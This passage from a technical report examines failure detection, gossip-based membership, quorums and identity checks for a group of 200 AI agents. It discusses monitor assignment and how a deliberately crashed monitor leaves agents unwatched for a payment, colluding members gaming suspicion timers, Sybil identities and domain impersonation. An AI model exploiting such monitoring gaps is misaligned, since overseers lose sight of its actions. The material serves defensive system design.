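Push becomes inefficient once most agents have the news. Suppose 180 of the 200 agents have it and each pushes it to a random peer. Most of these messages go to agents that already have the news, and about 8 of the remaining 20 receive nothing. If the 20 ask random peers instead, each fails only if it asks another uninformed agent, so about 2 remain. *On spreading rumor in heterogeneous systems* (2016) also notes that the number of uninformed members falls much faster with pull. Early on, however, pull may stall because the only agent with the news must wait to be asked.

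Push-pull does both in one exchange. *Asymptotics for Push on the Complete Graph* (2020) gives the expected time for push as log₂ n + ln n rounds plus a small term, or about 13 rounds for 200 agents. For push-pull, *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) proves an expected time of log₃ n + log₂ ln n rounds to within a constant, and the formula gives about 7 rounds for 200 agents. The base of the first logarithm changes from 2 to 3 because, early on, each informed agent informs about two others per round, one that it contacts and one that contacts it. A SWIM check behaves much like push-pull, since both the ping and the reply carry news.

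A false suspicion has to reach agent 57, and the refutation then has to reach every member that holds the suspicion before any of their timers runs out. Two full spreads take about 14 rounds, or 14 seconds if members exchange news once a second, which is longer than the 11.5-second timer. The suspicion will usually reach agent 57 before it has reached everyone, which shortens the total, but the margin is small. Members should therefore gossip more often than they check each other, and memberlist allows this by also sending gossip in separate messages.

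### Comparing whole lists

Members stop repeating an item after a fixed number of transmissions, so a member that was unreachable during that time could miss it permanently. Anti-entropy fixes this by having two members periodically compare everything they have. In memberlist, each member regularly exchanges its whole list with a randomly chosen peer, and for each entry both adopt the version that takes precedence by incarnation number.

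A member that had removed agent 57 from its list could copy it back from a peer with an old list. To prevent this, members can keep failed agents on their lists for a while, marked as failed. memberlist does this, and Dadgar and colleagues say it helps the group's lists converge more quickly. Members also exchange whole lists, but less often than they send ordinary gossip, because whole lists take more bandwidth.

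Even so, two members' lists can differ at any given moment. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) criticises SWIM for this, calling each member's outdated picture of the group a "ghost". Dadgar and colleagues say many applications can tolerate the differences. For those that can't, HashiCorp's Consul, a tool for finding services on a network, feeds the results of gossip into a list replicated across a few servers. This replicated registry, built on SWIM, would suit a company that runs all its agents itself.

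### Slow members that accuse healthy ones

HashiCorp's customers reported that healthy machines were being declared failed despite the suspicion stage. This happened because other machines were too busy to process their own messages.

Suppose agent 12 is overloaded. It pings agent 57, which replies at once, but the reply sits unread in agent 12's queue until the timeout has passed. Agent 12 then asks other members to ping agent 57, but their replies wait in the same queue, so it marks agent 57 as suspected. It doesn't read agent 57's refutation in time either, so it declares agent 57 failed and gossips this to healthy members, which accept it.

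Dadgar and colleagues reproduced this on 100 virtual machines by overloading the processors on some of them for five minutes. Overloading even one machine caused some false reports of failure. With four overloaded, healthy machines made hundreds of false reports that other healthy machines had failed.

Their remedy, Lifeguard, makes a member consider that it may itself be the slow one. It has three parts:

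- **Slower checks.** Each member keeps a score from 0 to 8. The score rises by one when a check fails, when a helper doesn't respond at all, or when the member has to refute a suspicion about itself, and it falls by one after each successful check. The member multiplies both its period and its timeout by the score plus one, so a one-second period can grow to nine seconds.
- **Longer suspicion.** A member starts with a long suspicion timer and shortens it as other members independently report the same suspicion. A member that isn't processing its messages doesn't receive those reports in time, so its timer stays long.
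- **Early notice.** Any member that pings a suspected peer tells it about the suspicion in the same message, so that refutation can start sooner.

The formula for the suspicion timer is

timeout = max(Min, Max − (Max − Min) × log(C + 1) / log(K + 1))

C is the number of independent reports received, and K, normally 3, is the number needed to bring the timer down to its minimum. In the configuration with the longest timers, the timer for 200 agents would start at its maximum of 69 seconds, six times the minimum, and fall to 40 seconds after one report, 23 after two and the minimum of 11.5 after three. This assumes that the reports are honest, since a few colluding members could shorten the timer at will.

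In the main test, Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 copies of Consul's membership software on one large machine and repeatedly froze message handling in 1 to 32 of them for up to 33 seconds at a time. The table shows totals across all runs, except for the detection times, which come from a companion test.

| Version | False declarations of failure | Of these, made by healthy members | Median detection time |
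| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWIM with suspicion | 339,002 | 1,326 | 12.44 s |
| With slower checks only | 229,574 | 436 | 12.42 s |
| With longer suspicion only | 10,174 | 89 | 12.42 s |
| With early notice only | 318,935 | 591 | 12.45 s |
| Lifeguard (all three) | 5,193 | 25 | 12.45 s |

Lifeguard removed more than 98% of the false declarations, mostly by lengthening the suspicion period. The drawbacks were small. Members sent 11% more messages but slightly less data, and the slowest 0.1% of detections took 21.2 seconds instead of 19.4.

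Operators can give up some of this accuracy for speed. With the shortest timers tested, the median detection time fell by about 47%, and healthy members still made 69% fewer false declarations than under SWIM. But the total across all members fell by less than 2%, because the slow members kept making false declarations.

These tests used ordinary programs, not AI agents. Dadgar and colleagues counted a failure declaration as false only if it concerned a member they had not frozen. If the group declared a frozen member failed and it resumed ten seconds later, they counted that as a correct detection. But when an AI agent pauses while its model works, its peers need to avoid declaring it failed. Lifeguard's results don't show how often they would make this mistake.

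Lifeguard also cannot handle the longest pauses, because its timeout for a single ping grows to at most 4.5 seconds and a slow tool call can take ten minutes. An agent should therefore run the membership protocol in a small separate process and add a progress signal, as with ordinary heartbeats.

*Snow* (2025), a protocol for broadcasting messages in a cluster, bases its health checks on SWIM and Lifeguard but sends the results along a balanced tree instead of by gossip.

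### Proposals to put gossip beneath agent protocols

In *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, Habiba and Khan (2025) propose gossip as a supplement to the two best-known agent protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. They argue that both protocols assume an agent already has the address of whomever it wants to contact, and that neither provides for recovery when an agent fails. With gossip, other agents would learn about newcomers as they start exchanging messages, and news of failures would spread the same way. Habiba and Khan present this as a research agenda rather than a complete design.

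Their argument about discovery is reasonable, but they go too far in suggesting that a group can reach consensus through repeated gossip. If two monitors each announce that they will take over the same shipment, gossip can deliver both announcements to everyone, but the agents still need a rule or a vote to choose between them.

In December 2025, Khan and colleagues turned the agenda into an architecture, the Gossip-Enhanced Agentic Coordination Layer (GEACL). Each agent would have five components:

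- an engine that exchanges news with peers by push-pull
- a service that supplies a changing selection of peers to contact
- a store for the agent's facts, task data and numerical representations of meaning (embeddings)
- a reconciler that resolves conflicts between two agents' stores
- a filter that spreads urgent news faster and holds back routine updates

In their example, a quality inspector in a factory notices a rise in defects at one workstation and spreads the news by gossip. The assembly arm then slows down, the transport agent sends parts elsewhere, and the planner uses MCP to request diagnostic data. It is sensible to use gossip for background awareness and direct calls for actions, but the architecture mostly names existing techniques for each component. It describes failure detection only briefly, with heartbeats spread by gossip and stages of suspicion and confirmation. A programmer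 would have to take the timers and precedence rules from SWIM.

SWIM uses gossip to spread small facts with a fixed order of precedence, such as "57 alive, incarnation 5". GEACL is supposed to use gossip to bring the agents' whole pictures of the world into agreement, but its mathematics supports only the spread of facts of the kind SWIM spreads.

The paper models the spread of a single fact with the usual epidemic equation, dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N), where I is the number of informed agents out of N and β is the rate of contact. The equation implies that the time a fact takes to spread grows with log N, which researchers proved for ordinary networks long ago.

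For whole world pictures, the paper defines D(t) as the sum of the differences between all pairs of agents and states that

D(t + 1) ≈ (1 − η) D(t)

The paper adds that convergence is guaranteed if η lies between 0 and 1. That is true, but it assumes that each round of gossip removes a fixed share of the disagreement, which needs proof. The paper says that η reflects the number of peers contacted, their variety and the way agents merge information, but doesn't derive it from any of these. The claim that convergence time grows only logarithmically also requires that η doesn't shrink as the group grows.

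The assumption is doubtful for language-model agents. When two SWIM members merge their entries for agent 57, they keep the one with the higher incarnation number, as every other member would. Written accounts of a delayed shipment have no such order, so if two agents merge theirs, the result may differ from everybody else's more than the originals did. Khan and colleagues concede that frequent merging can blur distinctions and spread outdated intentions.

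The paper has no measurements of whether gossip scales better. Its introduction refers to benchmark results, but its section on experiments states that it "does not report empirical results" and describes planned Python simulations in which lightweight processes stand in for the agents. One simulates five factory machines, each represented by its workload, queue length and operating status. The other simulates ten drones and ground robots searching a disaster area. These simulations are too small to show that gossip scales better, because five agents that all message one another send only 20 messages per round.

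### Agent systems that use gossip

The software manual page *Gossip Protocol* describes a runtime for AI agents that already keeps its membership list this way. Each node (a machine or process that hosts agents) sends its complete membership table to three others every two seconds. The other nodes mark a node as suspect after 15 seconds without a new heartbeat, mark it as dead after 30, and delete it after 120.

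This resembles an older scheme of gossiped heartbeats, which Gupta and colleagues analysed in 2001. Each node sends a fixed number of messages, but the size of each message grows with the group. With the settings in the manual, 200 nodes send 300 messages per second containing a total of 60,000 table entries, and 400 nodes would send 240,000 entries per second. This load is acceptable for a few hundred nodes, but it grows quadratically, which SWIM avoids. The table records the state of each node but only the names of its agents, so an agent that hangs on a healthy node still appears available.

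Two papers from 2026 measure decentralised agent networks, though they test discovery, or how an agent finds a peer that can do a job. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) simulated up to 200 nodes that went offline at random. A request counted as failed if it led to an outdated entry. Under the heavier of two failure settings, a central registry answered 87.5% of requests successfully. Kademlia, a method that spreads the directory across the nodes, returned outdated entries 11% of the time, and its slowest 5% of requests took nearly five seconds or more. A method that groups agents by topic kept a high success rate with less traffic than a broadcast to everyone. The comparison may be unfair to the registry, since every node except the requesting one could go offline.

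*Usable Agent Discovery for Decentralized AI Systems* (Dazzi, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) compared Kademlia with a gossip method. It varied whether nodes left the network and whether agents on running nodes had gone "cold", meaning they had to start up again before they could work. Kademlia was more robust and more efficient when the network was stable and when only nodes came and went. Gossip remained competitive, and could be faster, when the main difficulty was finding an agent that was ready to work.

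This result weakens Habiba and Khan's case for gossip as the natural way to find peers when membership changes often. It matters less for the 200 agents in the example. Each can hold the full list and look up a peer without asking anyone, so the difficulty is keeping the 200 lists accurate.

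## Acting on membership lists that are incomplete or disagree

Gossip keeps the 200 membership lists similar, but at any moment some are out of date, and in very large groups each member lists only some of the others. Each agent has to act on the list it holds, and the harm from a wrong entry depends on the action.

### Keeping only some of the peers

A partial view is a membership list that deliberately holds only some of the peers. A full list is easy to maintain for 200 agents, but in a group of 100,000, every arrival and departure would have to reach 100,000 lists. AI agents may need short lists even in small groups if the language model itself chooses which peers to ask, because describing 200 peers at 300 tokens (word fragments) each would add 60,000 tokens to the prompt. Only the list shown to the model would need to be short, since the program around it can still hold all 200 entries.

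A short list that never changes slowly fills with dead entries, so members keep swapping entries. In the protocol that Voulgaris, Gavidia and van Steen (2005), in *CYCLON*, describe, every member keeps a fixed number of entries, typically 20, 50 or 100. Each entry holds a peer's address and an age. Suppose agent 12 keeps 20 entries and swaps eight at a time:

1. Agent 12 adds one to the age of all its entries.
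2. It selects the oldest entry, here agent 57's, and seven others at random.
3. In this selection, it replaces agent 57's entry with a new one for itself, with age 0.
4. It sends the eight entries to agent 57.
5. Agent 57 replies with up to eight random entries from its own list.
6. Agent 12 discards any entry for itself or for a peer it already lists.
7. It puts the remaining entries in its empty slots, then in the slots of entries it sent away.

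Agent 57 updates its own list in the same way. It now lists agent 12, and agent 12 no longer lists agent 57. If agent 57 doesn't reply, agent 12 deletes its entry for agent 57.

Each working member circulates one new entry for itself per period, and about one old entry for it disappears, so the number of lists it appears on hardly changes. In a simulation of 100,000 members with 20 entries each, 80% of members appeared on 19 to 21 lists, compared with only 36% when members chose their partners at random instead of by age. Voulgaris and colleagues therefore suggest that members could monitor the peers on their lists, since every member would be watched. However, each member's watchers keep changing, so they would probably miss a gradual decline in an agent's work.

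A dead member issues no new entries, so its old ones soon become the oldest on somebody's list. When half of the 100,000 simulated members disappeared, the rest removed them from their lists in fewer periods than a list has entries. With 20 entries and the recommended period of ten seconds, that could take up to 200 seconds, while SWIM takes about 13 seconds to declare a crash in the example. The traffic is only about 320 bytes per member every ten seconds.

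Partial views survive mass failures because their entries are close to random. If half of the group fails, the chance that all 20 entries on a survivor's list are dead is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In the simulations, groups whose members kept more than about 85 to 90 entries were almost impossible to split, however many members failed. Groups whose members kept fewer than about 11 were much more fragile.

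Broadcasts can miss many live members even when the group is still connected. *HyParView* (Leitão, Pereira and Rodrigues, 2007) reports simulations of 10,000 members that measured how many survivors a broadcast reached before regular exchanges had refreshed the membership lists. With CYCLON, broadcasts reached fewer than half of the survivors once more than 40% of the group had failed, because members kept sending to dead peers.

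HyParView gives each member an active list of peers, with a permanently open connection to each, and a passive list of backups. In the simulation, the active list had five peers and the passive list had 30. Members pass each broadcast to all their active peers, so they notice a broken connection at the next message. A member that loses a connection tries random backups, deleting those it can't reach, until one accepts. A backup whose active list is full may refuse, unless the caller has no active peers left. Members refresh their passive lists through regular exchanges, as in CYCLON.

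With HyParView, broadcasts reached nearly all surviving nodes until about 90% of the group had failed, and about 90% of survivors even after 95% had failed. In their conclusion, Leitão and colleagues claim resilience only to failures of up to 80%. A version of CYCLON that they modified to detect dead peers through missing acknowledgements performed well with up to 70% of the group failed. Much of HyParView's advantage therefore comes from detecting failures quickly.

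Both papers simulated random failures among ordinary programs. They did not test an attacker who fills the lists with its own agents, a threat that calls for Byzantine-resistant sampling. HyParView also expels members that read their messages too slowly, which is another reason for an AI agent to have a small separate process manage its connections.

### How lists come to differ

Membership lists most often differ because messages are lost or delayed, since news takes about seven rounds of gossip to reach all 200 agents. Restarts can also cause differences. If agent 57 restarts with its incarnation number back at 0, peers that hold "57 suspected, incarnation 5" ignore its announcements until it learns of that entry and announces an incarnation number above 5.

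One-way links cause more persistent disagreement. For example, a misconfigured firewall might let agent 57's messages out but block everything sent to it. Peers that listen for its heartbeats would believe it is healthy, while peers that ping it would get no reply and suspect it has failed. Agent 57 would get no replies to its own pings either, so it would accuse healthy peers of failing, and those accusations would reach other agents. Suresh, Malkhi and colleagues (2018), in *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid*, report that such faults are common in the data centres of their company's customers.

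Membership lists differ most during a partition, when the network splits into parts that can't reach each other, because the members on each side conclude that those on the other have failed.

### Removed members that return

Deleted entries can come back from peers with old lists. The Redis manual page for the *CLUSTER FORGET* command gives an example with four machines, A to D. An operator tells A to remove D from its list. B then sends A a routine heartbeat that still lists D. A treats D as a new machine, contacts it and adds it back to its list.

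A deletion marker prevents this by recording the removal, so members that hold it ignore old entries for the removed member. In Redis, a machine that forgets D does not add it again for 60 seconds. The operator originally had to send the forget command to every other machine within that minute. Since version 7.2, the ban also spreads by gossip.

*Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (1989), a Xerox report, calls these markers death certificates and gives each a timestamp. A certificate cancels only older entries, so if the group later readmits agent 57, the new entry survives. Certificates would eventually fill all available storage, so members discard them after a fixed time, such as 30 days. If an old entry for a removed member resurfaces after that, it can put the member back on the list.

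A few randomly chosen members can extend the protection by keeping dormant copies of expired certificates and spreading them again if an old entry reappears. The report estimates that this would protect its system for several years instead of 30 days. The method fails if certificates take longer to spread than ordinary members keep them. Old entries then keep reappearing, and the reactivated certificates add traffic that slows spreading further.

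The 200 agents can keep markers for a long time, since a thousand markers of 100 bytes each take up only 100 kilobytes. Sixty seconds would be too short, because an agent that its operator pauses on Friday and resumes on Monday still has Friday's list. Markers should last longer than the longest expected absence, and an agent that has been away longer than that should discard its list and rejoin as a newcomer.

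The harm a returning entry does depends on why the group removed the agent. If agent 57 crashed, the next check fails and the group removes it again within about 13 seconds. If the group expelled it for leaking data and it is still running, it answers the check and stays on the list. To make an expulsion last, the group must also stop accepting the agent's credential.

### A split with two coordinators

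Suppose the 200 agents need one coordinator to assign shipments and release payments, and they always give the job to the lowest-numbered running agent. A network fault then separates 120 agents, including agent 1, from the other 80. Within about half a minute, each side has declared that the other has failed. The 120 keep agent 1 as coordinator, and the 80 appoint agent 4, the lowest number on their side.

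Both sides have followed the rule, but both coordinators may pay the same invoice. Gossip can reconcile the lists within seconds of the repair if some members still try addresses on the other side, but it can't reverse a payment.

The usual remedy, also used in replicated registries, is to let a coordinator act only if it can reach a majority of the last list that everyone agreed on. With 200 agents on that list, a majority is 101, so a group of 80 cut off from the rest must stop. The group must not calculate the majority from its own shortened list, on which 41 agents would look like enough.

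Redis follows a similar rule. The smaller side refuses to store new data after a set time without contact with the majority, and the larger side normally resumes a few seconds after that. Data that the smaller side accepted in the meantime may be lost. That may be acceptable for a database, but an agent can't take back money it has sent. A coordinator stranded with the 80 must therefore stop paying before the 120 appoint a successor, and leases are meant to ensure that it does.

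A majority rule can also stop every part of the group from acting. If the group splits into 90, 70 and 40 agents, no part has a majority. And if the manufacturer operates 120 of the 200 agents, it has a majority on its own, which gives it the kind of control that the other two organisations refused to give a registry's owner. The organisations could instead require a coordinator to have the support of a majority of the agents in each of at least two organisations. Any two pairs of the three organisations have at least one in common, and any two majorities of that organisation's agents share a member, so two coordinators could not both qualify if each member supports only one.

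### Gaps in monitor assignment

In the example, 20 monitors watch the other 180 agents, an average of nine each. Each monitor could work out which agents to watch with a hash, a function that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For every agent, it hashes the agent's name together with the name of each monitor on its list, and the monitor with the highest number watches that agent. If all 20 monitors hold the same list, every agent has exactly one monitor.

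Suppose monitor 7 is responsible for agent 57 and monitor 15 is next in line. If monitor 15 wrongly removes monitor 7 from its list, it also starts watching agent 57, so agent 57 has two monitors. If monitor 7 crashes and monitor 15 still lists it, agent 57 has none. If monitor 15 removes monitor 7 after the crash but an old entry puts it back on the list, agent 57 again has no monitor.

Databases that divide data among machines have had this problem. Apache Cassandra's *CEP 21 Transactional Cluster Metadata*, an accepted proposal to change how that database tracks its machines, describes machines trying to read data from others that don't hold it. According to the proposal, the result is a temporary loss of data that probably often goes unnoticed. A missing monitor would be just as easy to overlook, because no other monitor expects reports about agent 57.

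After monitor 7 fails, the gap lasts for

gap = detection + spreading + takeover

SWIM takes about 13 seconds to declare a crash, and the news takes up to 7 more seconds to reach monitor 15. Monitor 15 then needs, say, 30 seconds to fetch agent 57's recent work and have its model read it. If monitor 15 misses the gossip, it may have to wait up to 30 seconds more for a comparison of full lists, which memberlist runs every 30 seconds by default, according to Suresh and colleagues.

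| What happens | Detection | Spreading | Takeover | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor 7 crashes | 13 s | 7 s | 30 s | 50 s |
| Monitor 7 crashes and monitor 15 misses the gossip | 13 s | 37 s | 30 s | 80 s |
| Monitor 7 hangs but its heartbeats continue | 15 min | 7 s | 30 s | about 16 min |

The last row uses the 15-minute limit on progress from the earlier heartbeat example. In that case, faster gossip would hardly help.

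If one monitor crashes per day, nine agents go unwatched for 50 seconds, which is about 0.003% of the time the monitors should cover. That hardly matters if crashes are accidents, but an attacker who can crash monitor 7 at a chosen moment may need only one payment in those 50 seconds.

Having two monitors check the same agent takes some extra work, but a gap in monitoring can hide serious misconduct. It therefore makes sense to assign each agent to the two monitors with the highest numbers, so that if one crashes, the other still checks the agent.

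For planned changes, the group can copy Cassandra's proposed handover. A new machine first receives new data alongside the old machine and copies the existing data. It then takes over read requests, and the old machine stops receiving new data only after that. Each step waits until news of the previous step has reached a majority of the machines involved. Similarly, a new monitor should start watching an agent before the old monitor stops.

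### Which decisions can use a stale list

An agent can act on its own membership list if an error would soon become apparent and be easy to correct. It needs to agree on the list with the other agents first if acting on different lists could cause irreversible harm.

| Decision | What a wrong list can cause | What the agents need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing a task to a peer | The call fails and the sender tries another peer | Their own lists |
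| Sharing load | Some peers get too much work | Their own lists |
| Discovering a peer with a certain skill | The agent misses a newcomer | Their own lists |
| Assigning monitors | Gaps or double monitoring | Their own lists, with two monitors per agent |
| Sole authority over a resource | Two agents give conflicting orders | Agreement |
| Permanently removing a member | Some peers keep working with it | Agreement and a lasting record |
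| Spending from a shared budget | Both sides of a split spend the same money | Agreement, or a fixed allowance for each agent |

Monitoring sits between the extremes because requiring agreement can make it worse. In the 120 to 80 split, the smaller side has no majority, so under that requirement it couldn't reassign agents whose monitors are on the other side. If monitors act on their own lists instead, each side covers the agents it can reach.

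With allowances, agents don't have to agree on each purchase. If the group divides a budget of €10,000 into 200 allowances of €50, honest agents can't overspend, whatever their lists contain. But an agent can't use money that others leave unspent.

A proposal for Apache Cassandra divides information in much the same way. It moves membership and data ownership to an agreed log, while gossip still carries evidence for failure detection and information such as storage load. The change is due in version 6.0, according to *Transactional Cluster Metadata*, an unofficial preview of the documentation.

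The log numbers every change, and each message between machines includes the number of the latest change the sender knows about. A machine that is behind can therefore notice and catch up. Agents could include such a number in payment requests and refuse any request based on an older list than their own.

The proposal also argues that most Cassandra groups have at most a few thousand machines and change slowly, so they don't need gossip for membership. This weakens the case for gossip in the 200-agent group, at least for decisions in the lower half of the table. Khan and colleagues themselves list weak guarantees of consistent action as one of gossip's problems.

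### How large a quorum must be

A quorum is the number of members whose agreement is needed before a decision counts. Suppose two decisions each have the support of q members out of n. If no member supported both, there would be 2q different supporters. The group has only n members, so at least

2q − n

members must have supported both decisions.

Suppose the three organisations let seven agents decide on removals and large payments, and each decision needs five signatures. Two conflicting decisions would share at least 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 signers. Honest agents never sign conflicting decisions, so two liars are too few to get both approved. If two members are absent, the other five can still decide.

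| Signatures needed out of 7 | Signers that any two decisions share | Liars who still can't cause a conflict | Absences that still allow a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With five signatures, the group can cope with two liars or two absent members, but not both at once. If two members are absent, the liars still can't produce conflicting decisions, but they can block every decision by refusing to sign.

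If a group of n members acts only when q of them agree, and up to f members may lie or stay silent, it needs 2q − n > f to prevent conflicting decisions and q ≤ n − f to keep deciding. Together, these conditions require n > 3f, so a replicated registry needs at least four copies to tolerate one dishonest host and seven to tolerate two.

Seven agents from three organisations can't protect themselves against a whole organisation that turns dishonest. At least one organisation must supply three or more of the agents, and three dishonest agents are enough to cause conflicting decisions.

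### Agreeing on removals with Rapid

Rapid, the system that Suresh and colleagues built, gives all members the same sequence of membership lists and changes each list only by agreement. In their tests, every member had ten observers. Applied to the 200 agents, it works as follows:

1. Every agent starts with the same list and uses it to arrange the group in ten different rings. In each ring, an agent watches the next one, so all agents know who watches whom without exchanging messages.
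2. An observer that can't reach the agent it watches broadcasts an alert, which it can't withdraw.
3. Every agent counts the alerts about each peer. It ignores one or two, treats three to eight as unclear and accepts nine or more as reliable.
4. An agent waits until at least one peer has nine alerts and no peer has between three and eight. It then proposes to remove all peers with nine or more in one batch.
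5. If at least three-quarters of the agents, here 150, make the same proposal, the change takes effect without a leader. Otherwise, the group uses the slower Paxos protocol, which needs only a majority.

Rapid has two more rules to keep peers from remaining unclear forever. If a peer and one of its observers are both unclear, the other peers count an alert from that observer even if it never sent one. If a peer remains unclear for too long, its remaining observers add their own alerts.

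The high threshold of 150 keeps the two methods of deciding consistent. If 150 of the 200 agents made the same proposal and Paxos then consults any 101 agents, at least 150 + 101 − 200 = 51 of those consulted made that proposal. That is a majority of the 101, so no other proposal can appear to have won.

In the 120 to 80 split, the 120 members can't reach 150 votes but can decide through Paxos. Each of the other 80 has about six observers on the larger side, and the rule for unclear observers supplies the missing alerts. About one of the 80 will have fewer than three observers on the larger side, which will therefore keep it on the list at first and remove it in the next change. For the tested settings, though, the paper's proof covers only failures of up to a quarter of the group. The 80 must rejoin later or form a separate group.

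Suresh and colleagues tested Rapid against memberlist and against ZooKeeper, a widely used replicated registry. They ran 1,000 processes and caused faults in ten.

| Fault | memberlist | ZooKeeper | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | Lists shrank in several steps | Lists shrank in several steps | Removed all ten at once, about 10 seconds later than memberlist |
| Loss of all incoming messages in every other 20-second interval | Lists kept changing, and it never removed all ten | No reaction | Removed all ten |
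| Loss of 80% of messages | Never permanently removed all ten | Reacted after 110 seconds but did not remove all ten | Removed exactly those ten |

ZooKeeper did not detect the one-way fault because the affected processes could still send heartbeats. Rapid needed little bandwidth to stay stable, with each process sending an average of 0.71 kilobytes per second, compared with 0.64 for memberlist.

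Rapid also went through far fewer intermediate lists than memberlist. While a group grew to 2,000 members, Rapid's members reported 4 different group sizes, compared with 1,858 for memberlist's. Rapid finished in less than half the time.

In another test, Suresh and colleagues blocked messages between just two servers of a database. The database's own detector repeatedly removed and restored a key server, which reduced throughput by 32%. With Rapid, there were too few alerts about any server for them to count, so work continued without interruption.

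Rapid's developers ran these tests themselves, with ordinary programs. One advantage of Rapid for AI agents is that designers can choose how observers test them, for example by checking a progress counter as well as sending a ping. If the group removes an agent during a long pause, the agent must rejoin with a new internal identifier, but the application can keep using the agent's usual name and so preserve its work history.

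Rapid is designed to handle members that crash or become unreachable, and it assumes that members send honest alerts. With the tested settings, three dishonest observers could get a healthy agent removed, because their alerts would make its status unclear and, after a while, the honest observers would send alerts too. Rapid's votes, like those of any quorum, also provide little assurance if one party can join the group under 150 names.

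## Proving identity, admitting newcomers and withdrawing trust

Suppose the manufacturer starts a new agent, number 201, which contacts agent 12, one of the carrier's. Agent 12 has never dealt with agent 201 and has no registry to consult, so it has to check for itself whether the newcomer belongs to the manufacturer. The group also has to make sure that one newcomer gets one vote rather than 150.

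### An authenticated first contact

The check relies on digital signatures. Agent 201 has a key pair, made up of a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It signs messages with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then verify that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. A full first contact has five steps:

1. **Identifier.** Agent 201 gives its name, for example agent201.manufacturer.example. The name proves nothing, since anyone can claim it, but it tells agent 12 where to look. In the scheme that Nemethi (2026), in *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, drafted, agent 12 would look up a text record at a fixed place under the domain and learn the agent's address and protocol. Agent 12 has to trust the companies that run the domain name system (DNS) and whoever manages the manufacturer's domain.
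2. **Public key.** Agent 12 obtains the public key that belongs to the name. This proves nothing yet either, because an impostor can copy a public key.
3. **Challenge.** Agent 12 sends a random number it has never used before. Agent 201 signs the number together with both agents' names. This proves that the other side can use the private key now, and an impostor can't replay an old answer. Including agent 12's name prevents another trick, in which an impostor forwards the challenge to the real agent 201 and passes on the reply. Agent 12 has to trust that nobody has stolen the key.
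4. **Signed description.** Agent 201 sends a list of its skills, addresses and protocols. The signature proves that the holder of the key wrote the list. For its truth, agent 12 has only agent 201's word.
5. **Credential.** The manufacturer, as issuer, has signed a credential for agent 201's name and public key, valid until a given time. This proves that the manufacturer vouches for the key. Agent 12 has to trust the manufacturer to check its own agents and guard its signing key. It also needs a genuine copy of the manufacturer's public key, which the three organisations exchanged when they set up the group.

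Agent 201 then checks agent 12 in the same way.

If agent 12 stops after the fourth step, it can recognise the same peer next time and so build up experience with a stranger, but it has nobody to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

Even if all five steps succeed, agent 12 may be dealing with the wrong party. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment agent that is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it. The most common kind of web certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain, so the payment agent can't tell that the domain isn't the supplier's. The three organisations can avoid this by writing their domains and issuers' keys into their contract.

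### The Sybil attack

Signatures also don't stop one party from generating a thousand key pairs, which takes a computer a few seconds. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many identities to gain influence over the group. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, gave the attack its name and covers groups whose members know each other only through messages.

Members can test newcomers by making each one do work that takes computing power, storage or bandwidth. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest member the group is willing to admit can pass as ρ members, rounded down. This limit holds only if the group tests all identities at the same moment. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machines and create as many identities as it likes. If members instead accept anyone for whom q existing members vouch,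 q colluding attackers can bring in an unlimited number of fakes.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination among members. His proofs apply to identities in general, and AI agents make the problem somewhat worse. A test that only a capable mind could pass doesn't show that identities belong to different agents, because one language model can answer for all of them.

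Suppose the group in the example admits anyone who can run one small server. An attacker who rents 100 servers for an hour can pass as 100 agents, even if the group tests them all at the same time. Fakes then make up 100 of the group's 300 members, which is just enough to break the n > 3f rule for safe quorums. The attacker can return the servers after the test.

The available defences all bring back something central.

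A trusted issuer can check each applicant and give it one identity, but the group then depends on the issuer's honesty. Three issuers don't fully solve this, since the manufacturer could issue credentials to a thousand agents of its own. The contract should therefore cap each organisation's votes, however many agents it has.

**A cost per identity** makes fakes expensive. If an attacker with 100 fakes could steal €10,000, the fee must exceed €100 per identity to make the attack unprofitable. But the 200 honest agents pay the same fee, so they pay more than €20,000 in total to protect €10,000. A refundable deposit is cheaper for them, but somebody has to hold the deposits and decide who forfeits one. A blockchain can hold the money, though people still have to write the forfeiture rule. Ownership of ERC-8004's agents is concentrated, which suggests that low fees achieve little.

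**Invitations** let existing members admit new ones. If every member may invite two others, one attacker can create 126 fake members in six generations (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64). The group can limit this by giving each founder a fixed number of invitations to cover everyone who joins through that founder, directly or indirectly, and by cutting off any branch of invitees whose members misbehave. The founders then take the place of the issuer, and members need a shared record of who invited whom.

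**Existing social or legal ties** are hard to fake in bulk. SybilLimit, a protocol that Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2008, works on a network of real acquaintances. For each tie an attacker forms with an honest member, it admits a number of fake identities that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. For companies, the equivalent is a contract or an entry in an official register. An attacker can set up shell companies, but that takes longer than generating keys. Both kinds of company tie depend on a central institution, either the register or the court that enforces the contract.

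The three organisations already have such ties, so combining legal identity with a cap on votes seems best for them. An open network of strangers has no equally good option.

### Agent Name Service

Several projects now offer agents a standard way to prove who they are. Of these, Agent Name Service (ANS) has the most detailed rules. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the original proposal, made a certificate authority the root of trust and gave a second body, the registration authority, the job of checking applicants, including the legal entity behind each agent. The version of April 2026 ties each agent to a domain name instead. Registration works as follows:

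1. The agent's operator submits a domain name, a version number, the address of at least one service and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The registration authority asks the operator to publish a particular value in the domain's DNS records or on its web server. Doing so proves that the operator controls the domain.
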